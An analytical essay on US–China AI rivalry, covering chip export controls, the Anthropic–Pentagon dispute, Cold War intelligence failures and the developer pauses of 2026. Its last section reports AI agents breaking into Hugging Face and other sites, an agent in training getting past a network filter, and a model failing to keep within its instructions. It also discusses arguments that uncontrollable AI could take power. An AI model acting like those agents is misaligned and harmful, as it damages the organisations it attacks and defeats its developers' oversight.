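*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from Waltz's premise that no higher authority protects states, so each watches its strength relative to the others. The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 doesn't create such an authority. AI could change the balance of strength through the economy. If software can do skilled work, a country can enlarge its workforce by buying chips, and its supply of chips may come to matter as much as its population.

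AI could also produce a weapon that rivals cannot defend against, such as a cyberattack that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once but leaves nuclear deterrence intact. In a more extreme case, one state could locate all of its rivals' hidden submarines and missile launchers, and the rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them.

The same fear can hold a state back. A government that sees a rival getting close to such a weapon may sabotage the rival's data centres, much as American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter the great powers from trying for complete dominance. They don't think a voluntary pause by companies would change what governments want. Their argument concerns weapons that nobody has built, and two of them had a stake in the subject: Schmidt, a former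 head of Google, has invested in military technology, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier to the American military.

Dafoe and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describe a slower route. They studied electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into most parts of an economy. They argue that such technologies affect armies broadly but late, largely by making civilian industry more productive. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, for example, so a country with plenty of power stations could build more aircraft in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow this pattern and to favour armies whose countries already use it widely.

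If national power depends on how widely a country uses AI, a defence ministry has reason to care how quickly banks and factories adopt it, where power stations are built, and which engineers get visas. Almost any policy that spreads AI can then count as security policy. Companies gain a new argument for things they already wanted, and officials gain a reason to interfere in decisions that used to be commercial.

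The two accounts support different policies on chips. A government that fears a sudden, decisive weapon should keep chips away from its rival. One that expects power to come from decades of wide use has more reason to sell its technology abroad and less reason to worry about a lead of a few months. Since 2025, the United States has tried both to keep chips from its rival and to sell its technology abroad.

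### A plan to win

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It described a race for global dominance and listed more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation, exports of American chips and models to allies, and stricter enforcement of limits on selling chips to adversaries.

AI companies had asked for much of what was in the plan. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the government to override state laws on AI and protect its right to train on copyrighted material, warning that China would otherwise gain the advantage. The plan told federal agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. It made rapid development easier without requiring it, and imposed little on developers. Agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "ideological bias", but a company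 that ignored this would lose only its federal sales.

### Google drops a promise

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the contract lapse. It also withdrew from bidding for a military cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its new principles.

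Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

There is no public evidence that the government demanded that Google drop its promise. The Pentagon could offer or withhold contracts, and in July 2025 it awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had taken in about $350 billion the year before, so even the full $200 million was less than a thousandth of a year's revenue. Google had also won a share of other military cloud work while the promise was in force. Keeping the promise would have cost it some sales, perhaps large ones if the military market grew, but it had managed without them for almost seven years. Google's leaders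 chose to drop the promise, perhaps because they wanted the business or agreed with the government's aims, and cited the rivalry between states as their reason.

### The chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models, faced much firmer limits. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years arguing for more access to the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling a podcaster in April 2026 that giving it up was "a disservice to our country". He argued that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers, defending a commercial interest on grounds of national strength.

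In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. Both supporters and opponents of the sales appealed to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, while opponents in Washington wanted to deny Chinese developers the computing power.

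Beijing then held back most of the chips Washington had released. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had American licences but hardly any chips had arrived. China began to admit some in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

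On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in the previous quarter. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, Beijing was still refusing large imports, and Washington had just tightened its rules again, so we can't tell which of these ended the trade. Nvidia had wanted to sell, and Chinese companies short of computing power had wanted to buy, but both governments restricted the trade.

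The new American rule concerned renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips in the mid-2020s, but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is

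12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which is far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes American export controls, but its announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, takes that as a sign of a split inside the government. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its controls, but it now maintains that its rules have forbidden this kind of rental since 2023. A data centre that followed the earlier advice could therefore have been breaking the law.

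Estimates of what these limits cost Nvidia differ widely. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because customers elsewhere were already waiting for the newest chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both. If Kress is right, Nvidia loses little at first. The larger risk, which Huang described, is that Chinese chipmakers will improve with every order that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. This also complicates Washington's aims, since a ban that deprives China of computing power now may strengthen its chip industry over the next decade.

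Nvidia had made its sales to China depend on President Trump's goodwill, though it had not asked for export controls. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, linked US approval of H200 chip sales to China to the close relationship Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built with Trump.

### Buying Chinese

Beijing limited the imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. No company wants to be the first to train its models on a worse chip, but a government can break this lock-in by making all of them accept the early losses together. Domestic chipmakers such as Huawei then get the orders and experience they need. In the meantime, Chinese AI developers may fall further behind American ones, a risk Beijing is accepting for the sake of a stronger position later.

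In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention that January. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's only to run the finished model. The trouble reportedly delayed that model, R2, which DeepSeek had meant to release in May.

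The newspaper's report is plausible but thinly supported. It cited three unnamed people for the official encouragement and only one for the claim that the failed training was the main cause of the delay. It also attributed the delay to data labelling that took longer than expected. DeepSeek had never announced R2 or a release date, although Reuters had separately reported a target of early May. DeepSeek's own publications show that it trained an earlier model, V3, on Nvidia chips, and in August 2025 it said that a new version used a number format suited to forthcoming Chinese chips. DeepSeek was evidently preparing for domestic hardware, but these documents don't show whether officials pushed it to do so or how much time it lost.

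If the report is right, the state's pressure delayed DeepSeek by some months but didn't dictate which chips it trained its model on, since the company returned to Nvidia without any known penalty. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invited the pressure either. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, not money. A developer whose training failed on Chinese chips in late 2026 would have found it harder to return to Nvidia, because Beijing was by then deciding how many Nvidia chips could enter the country.

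### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had sought military customers. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it had worked with the American armed forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. It accepted all lawful national-security uses of Claude except mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated basic rights, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it said today's models are too unreliable. The objection to weapons leaves open what Anthropic would accept from a more reliable model.

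The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which purposes those were. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

When the talks broke down in February 2026, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. Instead, MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports, defence secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later he reversed course and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had publicly received before. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

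Hegseth's order originally barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. That could have ruined the company, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are military contractors. Government lawyers later stopped defending this version in court. They conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

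Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth relied on | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | 25 September 2026: a reasonable decision within Hegseth's powers |
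| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not out of the rest of the federal government, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed three earlier rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

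The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Pentagon's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, which is a serious concern about any tool that soldiers depend on. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the military version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could offer updates. Every frontier developer does both, and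 all of them train their models to refuse some requests, so a government could apply the same reasoning to any of them.

Anthropic's refusal cost it money but did not ruin it. The company gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April 2026 the judges called this harm "relatively contained". Later that year investors put another $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion.

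The dispute also showed that the government depended on Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud when the dispute began. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military kept using Claude for the bombing campaign in Iran after the ban. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offered to keep supplying the models at a nominal price until the Pentagon could replace them.

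Anthropic had partly invited the pressure. It had sought military work, and Amodei had publicly supported chip controls to keep democracies ahead of China, so he could not easily object when officials treated AI as a matter of national security. He wrote that the company and the Pentagon had much more in common than they had differences. But a supplier can agree that AI matters for defence without committing to every use of it, and the California judge noted that the Pentagon had always been free to choose another vendor.

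The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's two exceptions because other developers wanted the work. Its deal with OpenAI became public at about the same time as the ban on Anthropic. If every capable developer had insisted on the same exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a developer to do the work, or do without. In March, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers did not join them.

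## How much of the pressure comes from beliefs about rivals?

The United States and China restricted the chip trade because of what each thought the other might do with AI. Governments have misjudged their rivals before. Twice in the mid-twentieth century, the United States raced against a weapons programme that turned out to be tiny or abandoned, and it kept building weapons after it found out.

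### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Many people came to believe that Germany might be two years ahead in developing an atomic weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build one first, and spent about $2 billion on it. By the end of 1942, according to the museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industry to make one.

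American leaders didn't know this, so they sent a scientific intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, into Europe with the advancing armies. In November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg that proved Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. The Allies knew for certain by spring 1945, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

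Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb program, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, lists the reasons they gave for staying. Most often they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his own reasons for leaving, so he could not use them to persuade anyone. He also recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner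 in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Rotblat wrote this from memory forty years later and didn't claim to quote Groves exactly. But his account fits what happened, because the project acquired new purposes before it lost its first one. Some were serious, since Japan fought on until August 1945. But Japan was nowhere near having a bomb, so nobody could still claim that an enemy would build one first. The project then helped to create a real competitor, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of spies at Los Alamos.

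### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts believed him. A year after the announcement, the American intelligence agencies forecast how many launchers the Soviets would have, and the Air Force disagreed with the figures for the later years.

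| Middle of the year | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, which was huge and could not stay fueled for long. In 1960 American analysts could not confirm a single launch site outside the test range. Spy planes had not yet photographed much of the country, which could explain this. But the CIA also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and it saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force concluded that the evidence existed and that the agencies were failing to find it.

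By August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter note that the dissents supported each service's short-term interests. A large Soviet force was an argument for giving the Air Force more bombers and missiles, perhaps at the expense of the Army and Navy. The Army and Navy's forecast was the closest, even though it served their interests too. British analysts had much the same raw evidence but started from different assumptions, and their ICBM forecasts were more accurate than the Americans'.

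Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that same month. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September a new forecast, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), lowered the estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

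John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from him until he took office. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that in February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the Russians probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Kennedy then told the press that it was too early to judge, which Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* calls a lie. That seems too harsh, because as late as June the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, when the United States had about 42 ICBMs.

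The gap's disappearance did not stop the American build-up. That autumn, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by 1967. McNamara wanted to be able to destroy Soviet bases as well as cities after a Soviet attack, to deter attacks on allies, and to have a margin in case the Soviets built quickly. The Air Force wanted 2,600. McNamara calculated that the services' proposed forces would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years and would hit more military targets, but that in his middle case either force would destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

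Before Sputnik, President Dwight Eisenhower thought that twenty to forty long-range missiles would be enough. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) defended planning for "a worst plausible case" but conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

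### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is itself risky. Even if nobody is racing, such talk can make safety look like a handicap and cooperation look naive. If it helps start a real race, developers may cut corners and states may come closer to conflict. If someone wins, power may become too concentrated. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

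What rivals say can start a race because each side listens to the other. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told Chinese officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. When OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 to override state AI laws, it described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements like these and argues that officials and companies use them to defeat regulation. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win.

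Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers down a great deal, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead doesn't last. Well-designed rules often help companies innovate. And deregulation makes it easier for anyone to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, which endangers a country even if it leads.

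The third point is persuasive. The evidence for the second comes largely from environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. The first can also be used to argue the opposite, because if rivals catch up in months, a country that slows down could lose its lead in months too.

Abiri has better support for the claim that the argument can easily be used against any proposed rule. When the United States Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook users' privacy in 2018, his prepared notes included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese companies. China still regulates its own technology. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license chatbots before release, but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The argument doesn't always succeed in Washington. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that the country would otherwise lose to China, but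 in July 2025 the Senate struck the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

### "But China"

In 2026, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined why many Americans think China is catching up even though tests repeatedly show its models to be months behind. People in Washington said the United States needed a larger lead to be comfortable with *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. When Qian asked how large the lead needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

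Qian finds six perceptions behind the phrase "but China". Three are about inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three are that China is better at turning AI into products, getting people to use its freely downloadable models, and spreading AI through its economy.

China trains many scientists, and some well-known ones have returned from abroad. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and offer less computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

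The belief that China has an advantage in data is based on its surveillance system and closed internet platforms. But developers use raw text mainly in the first stage of training, and Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web. Later stages need specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still have to buy. Qian cites an estimate that these stages used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55 percent by late 2026.

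Qian concludes that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. This is convincing for the one- or two-year slowdown Qian has in mind, but less so over a decade, because China's electricity would matter much more if its chipmakers caught up. The figure for researchers also leaves out people who trained in China and never left, including many at DeepSeek.

If Ding and Dafoe are right that national power comes from using a technology widely, the three perceptions about use are harder to dismiss. But in that case a pause in developing frontier models should also do less harm to American power, because American banks and factories could keep adopting existing models.

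### A prize that nobody may control

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments racing to build artificial general intelligence wrongly assume that the state that builds it will control it and gain power from it. Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, expects that a system with high autonomy, broad abilities and more than human intelligence would take power instead of granting it.

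Suppose that a state has a 30 percent chance of controlling what it builds. Control is worth 100 to the owner and costs the rival 100, while losing control costs both of them 1,000. A state that builds first can then expect

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −670

A competitor's expected payoff is −730 if its rival builds first and 0 if nobody builds. It would rather build first than have its rival do so, but it would much prefer that nobody build. It would prefer building to nobody building only if it were more than 91 percent sure of keeping control.

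If Aguirre is right, the race is another stag hunt, and each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to stop. The rival's beliefs about control also matter, because a government that is sure it can control the technology will not be deterred by the danger.

His prediction about control is the weak point. One of his examples is that chatbots refuse to help mix a poison even if an employee of the developer asks, but the developer trained them to refuse. Better evidence would be a system that resists its developer's attempts to correct it.

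### Why a doubtful belief can still bind

The rivals in these arguments are real. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the panic to the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flight in 1957. The agency had its own forecasts to defend, but the surge did happen. The Soviets also went on to build more missiles. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, put their force at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so they could overtake them during a long enough pause.

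Some insurance is sensible when the facts are uncertain. In *Joseph Rotblat*, the physicist explains that he doubted the German threat well before he left the Manhattan Project, but stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. If the chance of a German bomb was 5 percent, spending $2 billion to deter its use was worthwhile as long as the bomb would have done more than $40 billion of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible, given that the United States spent roughly $300 billion on the war.

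Insurance can also cost too much or alarm the rival. McNamara warned Kennedy that seeking the ability to disarm the Soviets in a first strike could provoke an arms race. He also had cheaper insurance in factories that could make more than 60 missiles a month, and he was confident of detecting a Soviet build-up in time to use them. A government could similarly keep spare chips and power stations ready in case a rival's AI surged ahead. This works only if the government would notice the surge in time to respond, which people who expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough doubt.

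A false belief can leave people little choice if enough others hold it. Someone who knows her bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to. Similarly, an AI executive who doubts there is a race may lose investors who believe in it. In 1960 Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, would not use secret intelligence to rebut claims of a missile gap, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, and he narrowly lost the election.

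### Telling pressure from an excuse

People who fear a rival have a reason to find out what it is doing. The CIA worked out what a large Soviet missile programme would look like and then searched for the signs. The Air Force took the lack of signs to mean that the search had failed, so no photograph could have changed its mind. A large AI programme also leaves signs, such as data centres, chip purchases and released models that anyone can test. An official who says that China is about to win should be able to say what evidence of this kind would prove the claim wrong.

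Whether people make the sacrifices their fear implies is also evidence of how serious that fear is. Aguirre points out that Meta argued for American leadership in AI while releasing its most powerful models for anyone, including Chinese developers, to download. Meta could answer that American influence grows when foreigners build on American models, but a company that seriously feared Chinese use of its technology would have kept the models to itself.

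The clearest evidence comes when a rival turns out to be weaker than people thought. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort to build a bomb, so the German threat had been his reason for working on it. Those who stayed may have been just as sincere about Germany, but by 1945 they needed another reason to continue, and it is an open question whether that reason would have justified starting the project.

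Few people in AI have said in advance what would change their plans. Amodei of Anthropic came close in a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes, writing that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China. But he also wanted to keep that lead as large as possible. A government that hasn't decided beforehand how much of a lead is enough can always find a reason to widen it before slowing down.

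## Do the pauses of 2026 show that AI developers can slow down?

Amodei wrote his September essay during a run of pauses. Between July and the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped planned work that they could have continued. Neither company came near ruin, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A leading developer can evidently survive a short slowdown, but it is harder to say how much the two companies gave up, why they did it, and whether they could have gone on for longer.

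| Made public | Developer | What it held back | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
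| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of new safeguards | An agent in training had got past a network filter |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | The model had not reliably kept within its instructions in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

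Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Accounts of the September pause differ. Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got past the filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

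The July break-in began as a test of the hacking skills of a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents also turned a German software wiki into a message board, pulled American census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

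Both companies mainly paused particular kinds of training for a few weeks, and much of their other work continued. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

### Amodei changes his mind

Amodei had long argued that a slowdown wouldn't work. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, he agreed that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, calling the argument "absolutely correct". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he described the idea of slowing AI substantially as "fundamentally untenable".

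On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to reconsider. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally disobedient group of agents could take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

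He also explained why he had seen no point in a pause in 2023. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps.

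His rivals answered quickly. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, supported the call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal.

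Musk's version would not address Amodei's first worry. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, and may have more computer chips free to do so.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic's next pause was different because it delayed the start of a new model. According to UA.News, Amodei said the company had raised its safety and security standard for training its next generation of models and did not yet meet it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following them. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

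Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that a developer typically spends about seven weeks (49 days) in first place, which helps explain the difference. A company that waited 60 days by itself would often lose first place before it could use its best model for this research. A 14-day wait takes less than a third of the seven weeks.

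A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Developers would raise the limit in stages, and before each stage a company would have to prove that it could handle the dangers. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate the score in different ways, which makes it hard to compare companies' figures.

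OpenAI's statement, as UA.News summarises it, included no role for government and no penalty for companies that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that the whole industry must accept common standards, because a careful company would otherwise lose to careless ones. The limits would therefore bind OpenAI only as far as it trusted its rivals to observe them.

### Why did they stop?

Concern about safety is the simplest explanation for the pauses. It fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra well, since OpenAI gave up a product launch over its own test results, before the model could harm the public. It also fits Anthropic's delay, which followed no particular accident.

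Some of the concern came from employees. Amodei's first essay links to an employees' letter that is also titled "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Competition for such employees can push developers towards caution. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He claims that those companies almost always took more interest in a practice after a few candidates mentioned it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

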